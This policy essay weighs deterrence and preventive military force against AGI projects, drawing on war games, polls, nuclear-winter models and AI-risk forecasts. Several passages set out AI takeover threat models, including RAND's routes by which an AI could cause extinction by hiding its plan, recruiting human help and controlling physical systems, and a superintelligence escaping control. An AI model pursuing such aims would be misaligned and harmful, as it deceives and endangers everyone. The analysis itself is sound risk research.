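Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that deterrence might slow AI development, but they worry about what would happen if milder forms of sabotage stopped working. AI systems may become very good at finding and fixing software weaknesses, and governments may guard important projects closely. Cyberattacks have also rarely caused severe, precisely targeted damage, even in wars between countries that are good at them. If missiles became the only effective threat, a mistaken belief about one data centre could start a nuclear crisis.

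They add that MAIM works only if every important decision-maker already believes in it, because a leader who does not expect an attack has no reason to hold back. They expect deterrence to slow progress for a while rather than stop it for good, because better chips and algorithms will eventually allow frontier training without huge data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja also see MAIM as temporary. They hope it will hold for "some years", until governments can build a system that relies more on verification. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggested that states could agree to keep their computing centralised even after they no longer needed to, so that rivals could still watch and disrupt it. States would have to agree to this before cyberattacks stopped working and training spread to many small sites.

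Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not reject deterrence. An unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they say they cannot tell whether deterrence or a race would raise it more. They are also unsure whether deterrence would make AI safer. A slowdown would give researchers more time to make AI safe, but states might use that time to train systems to police and outmanoeuvre their rivals, and such systems could be more inclined to seek power.

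### Which disagreements are factual

Delaney's essay for IAPS breaks the prediction into three claims. In his example, the United States leads and China attacks, although the roles could be reversed or Russia could replace China.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | What critics dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | About 70% | Whether one country can get far enough ahead, and whether China would notice |
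| If so, China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% | Whether China would risk war, and whether the attacks would work |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% | Whether American leaders would compromise, and whether their projects could continue under attack |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%. Modest disagreements about each claim can change this result a lot. Someone who put all three at 90% would get 73%, while someone who put them at 50% would get about 13%.

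Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that these dynamics will slow AI by at least six months. By his own definitions that chance should be higher, because the first two claims together have a probability of 42% and the second already includes a six-month delay. The 25% also requires the United States to give way afterwards. His breakdown omits the case where the United States holds back because it expects an attack. China would then never need to make one, and the second claim would be false even though the threat had worked.

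All three are claims about facts, though nobody can test them yet. Whether to want MAIM also depends on values, and Delaney says reasonable people differ on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe, and how good a future shared with China would be.

An invented example shows how the last of these can lead people who agree on every probability to recommend different policies. Score extinction as 0 and a future dominated by the United States, with AI under control, as 100. Suppose that researchers have a 50% chance of making AI safe in a race and a 70% chance in a slowdown under MAIM, but that MAIM also brings a 10% risk of a nuclear war as bad as extinction. The race then scores 50. If a future shared with China is worth 80, MAIM scores 90% × 70% × 80, or 50.4, almost the same as the race. MAIM scores 63 if that future is worth 100, and only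 about 38 if it is worth 60.

### RAND's alternatives

In April 2026 Mueller, one of the three RAND critics, and David Frelinger proposed a strategy called AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, however quickly these change. An enemy would then have less to gain from attacking American data centres, and less chance of dominating the United States if it developed AGI first. They think the main danger is an all-out race driven by the belief that the winner will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They aim to avoid disaster and keep the country's options open whatever course AI takes.

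Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, is similar but includes diplomacy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence about AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare all of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

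Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, no single advance would justify a war, and a state practising MAIM would mostly be reacting to false alarms. But if recursive self-improvement could produce a large lead within months, his approach might leave too little time to adapt, and the case for disrupting such a project would be stronger.

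Resilience also addresses the fear of domination by a rival better than the fear of losing control of AI. A country with well-protected nuclear forces and power grids is harder for a rival to dominate, but it may still be helpless if a superintelligence escapes everyone's control. Hardened data centres would make it harder for outsiders to shut the system down. Mazarr's plan includes research on controlling AI, but neither RAND strategy would force a reckless project to stop.

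Moving from MAIM to resilience could also be dangerous. While the United States was hardening its sites, China might conclude that it was about to lose its last chance to disrupt them. Mazarr's mutual promises would be hardest to believe during this period, when they would also be most useful.

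## War games and opinion surveys

No government has yet had to decide whether to bomb a rival's data centre to stop superintelligence, so predictions about what leaders would do are mostly guesses. War games and opinion surveys test how people respond to hypothetical versions of that choice. Games usually involve a few experts who spend hours on a crisis, while surveys collect quick answers from hundreds or thousands of ordinary people.

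### Games about the race to AGI

In *Intelligence Rising*, a strategy game about the future of AI, players run governments and technology companies that compete to build the most advanced systems. They spend resources on research, diplomacy or secret operations, and dice help decide what succeeds. The developers drew their conclusions from 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), they found that governments that think they are falling behind "sometimes resort to military action" to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative AI. The developers have grown more concerned about this over time.

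This finding is an impression from the people who ran the games rather than a count of attacks. They also noticed that disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress without stopping it, and made the rivalry less stable. The histories of attacks on nuclear programmes suggest much the same. But the game adds little independent evidence, because its designers decided how much a chip shortage would slow research.

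The games are better evidence about how players behave. In one, with five players and a game master, the person playing China put large resources into secret moves from the first round and gained a powerful advantage in cyber operations. The American team later tried to arrange an international agreement to stop advanced AI. A government proposing such an agreement may therefore be negotiating with a rival that has already prepared to attack its computers.

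In a tabletop exercise from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the instructions described China's leaders as competent and unwilling to accept either the risk of extinction or American dominance. Yet one participant thought afterwards that China could have been bolder, and wanted to try again with an earlier push for a deal. A strong motive to stop a rival evidently doesn't always lead a player to attack, though another player might have used the same instructions to justify a strike.

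RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI, in which participants advise the American president during a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of one scenario, Two Moonshots. Participants first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed what it regards as the threshold for AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

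Participants' recommendations varied with their beliefs about AGI. Those who expected the first country to build it to gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried most about safety would trade some of America's lead for an understanding with China. This fits Burdette and Demelash's conclusion that belief in a lasting first-mover advantage makes a preventive attack more likely. But the beliefs may not have caused the recommendations, since people who already favour a hard line on China may also be more inclined to believe that AGI would be decisive.

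Participants also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's claim were credible, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly. The government would struggle to do that while bypassing the usual procedures, which exist partly to catch mistakes. The false report in 2026 about a Chinese ship's cargo shows why such checks matter.

Two Moonshots can't show how China would respond to an American attack, because all its participants advised the American side. In April 2026 RAND followed it with Breakwater, which simulates both American and Chinese decisions under uncertainty about AI progress. Because it includes both sides' decisions, such a game can in principle provide evidence about *r*, the risk of nuclear war.

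### How much a few games can show

Rich Girven, of RAND, counted 52 two-hour sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. That averages about 13 players a session and six sessions a scenario. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has now run hundreds of simulations.

Six sessions are too few to estimate the chance of a rare disaster. If none of six games ended in nuclear war, the true rate in games of that kind could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 games of the same scenario, with none ending in nuclear war. In the earlier examples, the difference between 1% and 39% often determined whether force was worthwhile.

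Two hours is also short, so the exercise mostly records first reactions. In October 1962, Kennedy had nearly a week between learning about the missiles in Cuba and announcing the blockade, and in that time several of his advisers moved away from an immediate airstrike. Leaders in a real crisis over AI might have more than two hours, unless they believed an intelligence explosion had begun.

Another problem is that the designers decide how powerful AI will be and when it will arrive. Players who hear from a game master that a system will be transformative have no reason to doubt it, whereas a real president would hear conflicting advice. Games may therefore exaggerate how often a government would become frightened enough to attack. They may also exaggerate how willing it would be to take risks, because players don't suffer the consequences of a nuclear war they start.

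The exercise that Stokes proposed would have the same limits, so a calm ending would not show that a real strike would end calmly.

### Nuclear war games

The United States has a longer record of games about nuclear war, and some of the players held or later reached high office. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied 26 American games from 1958 to 1972 and found that the players were generally reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Their lives were not at risk, so their restraint is hard to explain as fear of death, though they may have been protecting their reputations in front of colleagues.

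A 1983 Pentagon game called Proud Prophet ended very differently. Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part, later wrote that the American side used a few nuclear weapons, hoping the Soviet side would accept a ceasefire. The Soviet team responded with a massive attack, and by Bracken's account at least half a billion people died in the first exchanges. But Americans were playing the Soviet leaders, and the game had already reached a major war before anyone used a nuclear weapon. The result is a reason to doubt that an enemy would treat a limited nuclear strike as limited, but it is much weaker evidence of how China would respond to a conventional attack on one data centre.

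A more recent set of games is closer to the sabotage that MAIM relies on. Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer put 580 players through a simulated crisis between nuclear powers. They varied whether a team had a secret way into the enemy's nuclear command system and whether its own system was vulnerable. Teams that feared a cyberattack did not rush to use nuclear weapons. Teams with a way into the enemy's system were the greater danger, because their confidence in it encouraged them to attack the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively.

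If the same holds for AI, a government that is sure its hackers can disable a rival's project may be more dangerous than one that only fears the project. In the two-period example, a higher chance of success and a greater fear of domination both make war more attractive, and these games support the first effect more strongly. The parallel isn't exact, because the teams' cyber weapon worked against nuclear forces, while breaking into a company's training cluster would not protect the attacker from nuclear retaliation.

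### American polls on preventive war

Preventive war against the Soviet Union was never popular with the American public, and polls around 1950 found only a minority in favour. In 1954 Gallup asked whether the United States should go to war with Russia while it still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen weapons. Only about one person in seven agreed, even though the question included the main argument for attacking. Most voters seem to have shared Eisenhower's opposition to such a war.

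Americans were more willing to use the bomb in a war that had already begun. In August 1950, soon after the Korean War started, 28% approved of using it there. By November 1951, after heavy losses to Chinese troops, 51% approved, though the later question specified military targets, which may explain some of the increase. Still, the gap between the Korea and Russia answers suggests that many people objected more to starting a war than to using nuclear weapons.

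### Sagan and Valentino's experiment

In 2017 the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published an experiment on whether Americans would support using nuclear weapons against Iran. The polling company YouGov had surveyed a representative sample of Americans in July 2015. In the scenario, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier and kills 2,403 people, the number who died at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades Iran, but its advance stalls after it loses 10,000 troops.

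The president must then choose between marching on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more Americans, and bombing Mashhad, Iran's second-largest city, to shock the government into surrender. Different groups of respondents read different versions.

| Version | Share who preferred to bomb Mashhad |
| --- | --- |
| Nuclear attack kills 100,000 civilians | 56% |
| Nuclear attack kills 2 million civilians | 48% |
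| Conventional bombing kills 100,000 civilians | 67% |
| Nuclear attack kills 100,000 civilians, but a negotiated peace is the alternative | 40% |

Multiplying the civilian deaths by 20 reduced support by only eight points, while changing the alternative from an invasion to a negotiated peace reduced it by 16. Support therefore depended heavily on which alternative the researchers chose to offer. A poll that offered only "bomb the data centre" or "let the AI be built" would leave out the milder means in the fourth premise, and would probably find more support for bombing than one that included a treaty.

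Support also depended on whether people were asked what they preferred or what they would approve. In the version with 2 million deaths, 48% preferred the nuclear attack, but about 60% said they would approve if the president ordered it. Some people evidently would not have chosen the attack themselves but would have supported a president who did.

Sagan and Valentino also repeated a question from 1945 about what the United States should have done with its first atomic bombs. In the original survey, 54% chose dropping them on two cities, as Truman had done, and another 23% would have quickly dropped many more. By 2015 those shares had fallen to about 29% and 3%. But the Iran experiment found that a majority would still use a nuclear weapon if they thought it would save American troops, so the decline does not show that Americans had turned against nuclear weapons.

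However, the experiment is weak evidence about preventive attack, because Iran strikes first in the scenario. The scenario is also about ending a war, whereas a strike on a data centre might start one. Respondents read that Iran's forces were already badly damaged, and they had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation. A survey question about China would have to mention the risk of retaliation.

### Surveys about attacks on weapons programmes

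Sagan and Valentino's earlier experiment with Daryl Press, published in 2013, is a better parallel. Respondents read that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a site in Syria, and chose between nuclear and conventional weapons to destroy it. About 19% preferred nuclear weapons when both options had a 90% chance of success, and just over half did when the conventional attack had only a 45% chance.

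Here the public cared a great deal about *s*, the chance that force would work. This makes claim (b), a conventional strike, harder to separate from claim (c), a nuclear one. Yudkowsky supports conventional strikes and rejects nuclear ones, but many voters might accept nuclear weapons if conventional ones looked likely to fail. They might be less willing if the target were a site in China rather than a terrorist hideout.

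The target's identity matters even for conventional attacks. Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain about bombing the nuclear sites of an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. About 34% supported an attack if the country was not a democracy, and 21% if it was. Americans showed a similar difference. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that governments were also more likely to attack highly autocratic countries. Americans might therefore accept an attack on a data centre in China more readily than an attack on an identical one in France, although a superintelligence that escaped control would be equally dangerous in either country.

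Polls about actual preventive attacks help show how far to trust surveys about hypothetical ones. After the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, a CNN poll found that 44% of Americans approved and 56% disapproved. So a president can't count on public support after an attack, even one against an unpopular government without nuclear weapons.

### Polls on using force against AI

No pollster seems to have published a survey between 2023 and 2026 asking whether people would support military force, or accept a risk of war, to stop dangerous AI. So nobody knows how many people share Yudkowsky's view, or whether Americans would feel differently about a strike on China than about a Chinese strike on the United States.

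Writing a fair survey question would be difficult because respondents would need to know how likely the AI is to cause a disaster, whether a strike would stop it and how great the risk of nuclear war would be, and experts disagree about all three. A pollster could supply estimates, but the answers would then show only what people would choose if those estimates were true. Without them, two people could both answer "yes" while imagining very different risks.

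A survey would also need separate questions for the four claims set out earlier. Someone might accept a small nuclear risk to enforce a treaty that both the United States and China had signed, but oppose a surprise attack on a country that had refused to join. A single question about "military action to stop AI" would not distinguish between these views. It would also help to ask people about an attack on their own country's data centres, as the LessWrong discussion did.

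### Why players and the public might differ

The experts in Pauly's games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, while a majority of the public in one version of the Iran experiment preferred to use one. The two groups faced different problems, so these results don't show that experts are more cautious. Survey respondents chose between outcomes the researchers had described in advance, including an Iranian surrender. The players faced opponents who could retaliate, and had to defend their choices to their teammates. Voters and officials alike might be more cautious in a game than when filling in a questionnaire.

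A survey could test this by giving war-game players and the public the same AI crisis scenario. The answers would matter most to a government making threats. If voters oppose a strike in advance but many of them would support a president who ordered one, a rival might dismiss a serious threat as a bluff.

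## Estimates of the harm on each side of the comparison

Past attacks and war games are mostly evidence about *s*, the chance that force would work, and *r*, the chance that it would lead to nuclear war. The rest of the inequality *p* × *s* × *E* > *r* × *W* depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill and how likely AI is to kill more. Scientists have modelled nuclear war in detail, though their results differ by billions of deaths, while estimates of the danger from AI are almost entirely opinion.

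### Deaths from nuclear war

A large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions of people directly, but in the highest estimates most deaths come from starvation. If the black smoke from burning cities rose into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out, it could dim the sun for years and ruin harvests in countries that took no part in the war.

*Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war* (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026) reviews this research. Lili Xia and Alan Robock produced the best-known famine estimates with other colleagues in 2022. They put six amounts of smoke into a climate model and used the resulting weather to predict harvests of maize, rice, wheat and soybeans, and catches of sea fish. From these, they estimated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

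They assumed that international food trade would stop, that people would already have eaten the stored food, and that half the grain now fed to livestock would go to people. They also assumed that each country would feed as many people as it could at 1,911 calories a day and that everyone else would starve.

| War | Weapons | Smoke (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
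| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India–Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 50 kilotons | 27 | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 250 of 100 kilotons | 37 | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies–Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

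The last two columns overlap because the researchers did not subtract people the bombs had already killed. They also used 2010 populations, which totaled 6.7 billion in the countries they covered. The largest war would starve about 80% of those people. The same share of today's 8.2 billion would be about 6.5 billion.

These figures depend heavily on what survivors do. If countries shared their food equally, wasted none and gave people all the grain now fed to animals, there would be enough for everyone even in the fifth war in the table, for which the estimate is 2.5 billion people starving. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) cites modelling in which continued trade and a rapid switch to foods such as seaweed might prevent many or even all famine deaths. But governments would have to organise this just after a nuclear war, and some food exporters banned sales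 abroad during the much milder rice crisis of 2007–08.

Other omissions make the estimates too low. The models leave out radioactive fallout, shortages of fertiliser and fuel, the breakdown of public order, and damage to the ozone layer, which would let in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that even a war between India and Pakistan would cause thousands of extra deaths from skin cancer, though far fewer than the famine would kill.

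### The dispute over smoke

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues simulated the smallest war in the table and found no nuclear winter. The simulated fires produced 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain and snow soon removed it. When they instead put 5 million tonnes into the upper troposphere, the climate changed about as much as in earlier studies. They therefore disagree with Robock's group mainly about how fires behave.

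*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) showed that the climate effects depend heavily on how much fuel burns. In its simulations, the global climate did not change when the fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre. When 100 simultaneous firestorms burned 16 grams per square centimetre, smoke reached the stratosphere and blocked sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. Nobody knows how much of a modern city would burn. Jehn reports that existing estimates range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed".

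The two sceptical studies came from Los Alamos and Livermore, laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, argues that the laboratories have a stake in the answer, because severe cooling would make even a successful first strike disastrous for the attacker. University scientists who favour disarmament also have a stake in it. These motives aren't evidence of how high smoke rises, and the Livermore result falls between the two camps. A better reason for caution about the Los Alamos study is that outsiders can't easily get the data and code they would need to repeat the calculation. The severe estimates have a similar weakness, since Jehn notes that a few researchers produced most of them, often from the same simulations.

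The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the dispute without running its own models. It concludes that uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to their effect on harvests. It also considers a country more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, and its large-war scenario uses 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the 4,400 in the table. A United Nations panel is due to publish a new study in 2027.

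The laboratories simulated a war with 100 small weapons, so their results do not refute the estimate of 5 billion deaths from a war more than 40 times as large. But that estimate is for a very large war with flammable cities and almost no cooperation, so it belongs near the pessimistic end of the range. Near the optimistic end, the forum post *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* estimates an average of 75,000 famine deaths a year from the risk of nuclear cooling. If the chance of a large nuclear war were 1% a year, that would mean 7.5 million famine deaths per war.

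A war over Chinese data centres might be smaller than one with Russia because China has far fewer warheads, but Robock and his co-authors think a war between the United States and China could produce as much smoke as the largest war in the table.

### Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

In 1958 President Eisenhower's security adviser, Robert Cutler, warned him that a nuclear war might extinguish life on the planet. Few researchers now expect that. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, explains why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). People are too numerous and too spread out for bombs to hit them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Even burning the most flammable places on Earth would make less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did. In the 2022 famine study, Australia could still feed much of its population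 after the largest war modeled.

*Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, also considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would cause extinction directly. It could still do so indirectly, because a small, hungry population without industry or medicine might not survive a later pandemic or another war. Most simulations of nuclear winter stop after 15 to 20 years, so they can't rule out slower damage to the climate and ecosystems.

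### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

AI has no equivalent of the crop model. Researchers mostly ask people for probabilities, and the answers depend on whom they ask.

The widest gap appeared in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 and reported in 2023. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, spent months trying to persuade each other, with little success. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

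| Median forecast for the period to 2100 | Superforecasters | Specialists |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe caused by nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, but both groups thought AI several times more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The threshold for a catastrophe also matters for the comparison with war. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's newest survey on the subject, still sets it at the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. A 12% chance of such a catastrophe is therefore a 12% chance of at least 820 million deaths, not necessarily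 8.2 billion.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Some people at AI companies give higher figures. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Biddle, put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% in September 2026. Hubinger knows the technology well, but people who already fear AI may be more likely to choose such work, so his colleagues' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

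Vermeer's team instead asked how an AI could kill everyone, and found two plausible routes: a combination of engineered diseases, and industrial gases that would heat the planet far more than carbon dioxide. Either would be extremely hard. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 800,000 alive. An AI would also need to adopt extinction as a goal, control the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding its plan, and keep itself running after society collapsed.

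Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could hunt down the survivors over any length of time. This is a good answer to the point about 800,000 survivors, but it assumes the AI has already taken control, which is the step people dispute most. If an AI did take control, humanity would lose its future even if some people survived.

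### How the forecasters have done since

In 2022, superforecasters underestimated AI progress even more than specialists did. They gave an average probability of 9.7% to a set of advances that later happened, while the specialists gave 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*.

In nearly all their forecasts, a later panel of experts still expected much slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who warned of imminent superintelligence (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Wide disagreement among the experts accounted for about half the variation in their forecasts.

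Superforecasters have changed their minds since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert 2030.

The specialists could still be wrong about extinction, since a forecaster can misjudge how fast AI improves and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The errors matter most if forecasters gave low risk estimates because they expected slow progress. In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 0.73% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, about a third of their estimate for the whole century. If the technology arrives decades earlier than they assumed, more of the risk falls before 2050, but the total need not rise much.

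### The break-even risk

If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people, and enforcing a ban would cut its probability by 5 percentage points, enforcement would save an expected 410 million lives. If a nuclear war would kill 5 billion, enforcement would break even when it raised the probability of war by 8.2 percentage points, because 8.2% of 5 billion is also 410 million. If enforcement cut the probability of an AI catastrophe by only 0.2 points, the expected saving would be 16.4 million lives, and the break-even increase in the probability of war would fall to about 0.33 points.

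Both reductions in extinction risk correspond to views that people hold. If force has a 50% chance of preventing extinction, it lowers a 10% risk, which is close to Hubinger's figure, by 5 percentage points and the superforecasters' 0.38% by about 0.2 points. The next table varies the chance that force works.

| Chance of extinction by AI | Force works 50% of the time | Force works 10% of the time | Force works 1% of the time |
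| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 8.2 points | 1.6 points | 0.16 points |
| 3% | 2.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.05 points |
| 0.38% | 0.3 points | 0.06 points | 0.006 points |

Each entry is the largest added risk of a war killing 5 billion people that the expected saving in lives would justify. If a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centres carried a 10% risk of such a war, far below Kennedy's estimate for the Cuban crisis, it would not be justified in any of the nine cases.

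Kahn's distinctions between death tolls matter here because a war with fewer deaths changes the result. If the smoke did little harm and the war killed only the 360 million people who die directly in the largest scenario, every limit would be about 14 times higher. With a 10% chance of extinction and a 50% chance that force works, even a certain war would kill fewer people than force would be expected to save. With the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk and the same chance that force works, the limit would be about 4 percentage points.

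These sums leave out the benefits of AI that would be lost under a ban. Vermeer rejects shutting AI down because people care a great deal about those benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. About 60 million people die each year. If safe AI would have halved that number, enforcement with an even chance of success would prevent AI from saving an expected 13.5 million lives a year, after allowing for the 10% chance that AI would have been a disaster. After about 30 years, these losses would offset the 410 million lives saved by enforcement. The assumption about AI's benefits is optimistic, but someone who accepts it has reason to prefer a short pause to a permanent ban.

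### Stopping AI or only delaying it

The calculation so far assumes that force prevents the catastrophe permanently. Past attacks on nuclear programmes usually only delayed them, and a delay is better measured in years of life than in lives. Suppose that force has an even chance of postponing a 10% risk of extinction by five years, after which the risk returns unchanged. The expected gain is about 2 billion years of life (5% of 8.2 billion people, times five years). If the 5 billion people killed in a war would each have lived another 40 years, the loss would be 200 billion years of life. The limit on the added risk of war then falls from 8.2 percentage points to about 1.

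A delay is worth more if researchers use it to make AI safer. If five years of work would lower the risk from 10% to 8%, part of the gain would be permanent.

Claim (d), that a nuclear war would be better than building the technology, depends partly on whether the war would stop AI. It would probably set development back a long way. Advanced chips need factories, machines and materials from many countries, and governments facing famine would have little electricity to spare for training runs. But textbooks, papers and copies of existing models would survive in many places. Some countries in the Southern Hemisphere might keep working industries, and survivors might want powerful AI for defence.

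The death toll of a nuclear war should matter even to someone certain that AI will kill everyone. If AI were going to do so in ten years, the world's 8.2 billion people would have 82 billion years of life left between them. If a nuclear war killed 5 billion now, the other 3.2 billion would need almost 26 years each to reach the same total, so the war would have to delay AI by about 16 years to break even. This calculation ignores births, ordinary deaths and how miserable those years would be. If the chance of AI killing everyone were 10%, the case for war would fail, because the war would certainly kill 5 billion people to avoid an expected 820 million deaths.

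### Counting future generations

Many people who worry about extinction think its worst effect is the loss of everyone who would have lived later. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills 100%. Unlike most people, he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and civilisation might last for a very long time.

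At today's rate of about 130 million births a year, another 800 years would add roughly 100 billion people. If each of them counts as much as a person alive now, cutting the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points would save about 5.6 billion lives in expectation, more than would be lost in a war that kills 5 billion. If humanity would otherwise last a million years, 130 trillion people would be born, and cutting the risk by one in 26,000 would outweigh the same war. On these assumptions, extinction is worse than almost any war that leaves survivors able to recover.

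But a nuclear war also endangers the future. Let *e* be the chance that such a war would permanently destroy humanity's prospects, whether by extinction or by a collapse from which it never recovered. If the future is large enough to swamp every other consideration, enforcement is worthwhile only if

*p* × *s* > *r* × *e*.

The size of the future appears on both sides and cancels out, so the answer is the same for a trillion future people as for a quadrillion. Dividing the tournament's median forecast of nuclear extinction by its forecast of nuclear catastrophe gives an *e* of roughly 2% for superforecasters and 7% for specialists. Neither figure includes the chance of a collapse without extinction, so the next table also has a value of 20%.

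| Cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe | *e* = 2% | *e* = 7% | *e* = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | No limit | 71 points | 25 points |
| 0.2 points | 10 points | 2.9 points | 1 point |

Counting future generations therefore makes force easier to justify, but only up to a limit. With a 0.2-point cut, that limit rises from 0.33 points to between 1 and 10 points. If an attack only postponed the same danger, counting future generations would not strengthen the case for it, however many people might live in the future.

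### Objections to the calculation

One objection is that such reasoning can justify anything. If 130 trillion lives are at stake, a government could defend starting a nuclear war to stop a physics experiment with a one-in-20,000 chance of destroying the Earth. It could also use the same reasoning to defend a war to protect an AI project, because AI might prevent an engineered plague.

Defenders can answer that the calculation must include every effect on the future, including the danger from the war and the disasters that AI might prevent. They can also ignore probabilities below some threshold, as people do in everyday life. Neither answer helps much with AI, since nobody can list every effect, and chances of 0.38% and 10% are too large to ignore. Some philosophers would count only the 8.2 billion people alive now, because they think a person who never exists has lost nothing. Others hold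 that there are limits to what any calculation can justify, because we have duties to the people a war would kill.

The probabilities may also be too unreliable to support a decision about war. Grace and her colleagues worded the question about extinction differently for different researchers. The median answer was 5% when they asked about AI causing extinction or a permanent loss of power, and 10% when they asked about AI causing the same disaster because humans could not control it. The change in wording doubled the median, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely.

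Fearon raises a related doubt about how anyone can assess a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people could not have conceived of viruses, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. Ignoring the risk because it is uncertain would mean treating it as zero, which the evidence does not support either.

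That reply is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but justifying a war requires much more precise estimates. Between the extreme cases above, the chance of extinction varies by a factor of 26, the chance that force works by a factor of 50, and the deaths in a war by a factor of 14, so the acceptable risk of war varies by a factor of more than 18,000. Safety research and talks between governments add little or nothing to the risk of war, so they can be worth doing across most of that range.

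## Moral and legal arguments about preventive force

A strike that seemed likely to save more lives than it took could still be wrong or illegal if nobody had the right to carry it out. The fifth premise of the argument for force is that someone has that right, and estimates of death tolls cannot settle whether this is true.

### The just-war tests

Philosophers usually judge a decision to go to war by just-war theory, a set of tests that Christian thinkers developed over centuries. A just war has to pass all of them.

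| Test | What it requires | A data centre believed to be training a dangerous system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just cause | A wrong grave enough to justify killing, normally armed aggression | Doubtful, since the owner has attacked nobody and may not want to |
| Last resort | No peaceful means would work | Passes only if talks, sanctions and chip controls have failed or would take too long |
| Proportionality | The war does not do more harm than it prevents | Depends on the risks of extinction and of nuclear war |
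| Likely success | A reasonable chance of achieving the aim | Passes more easily if the aim is to interrupt one training run than to end a country's AI programme |
| Proper authority | A legitimate body makes the decision | Disputed, since each government might claim the right to decide |

A preventive attack can rarely be both a last resort and likely to succeed, because past attacks on nuclear programmes worked best early. An AI training run may take only months, so it could finish before sanctions, which can take years, have any effect.

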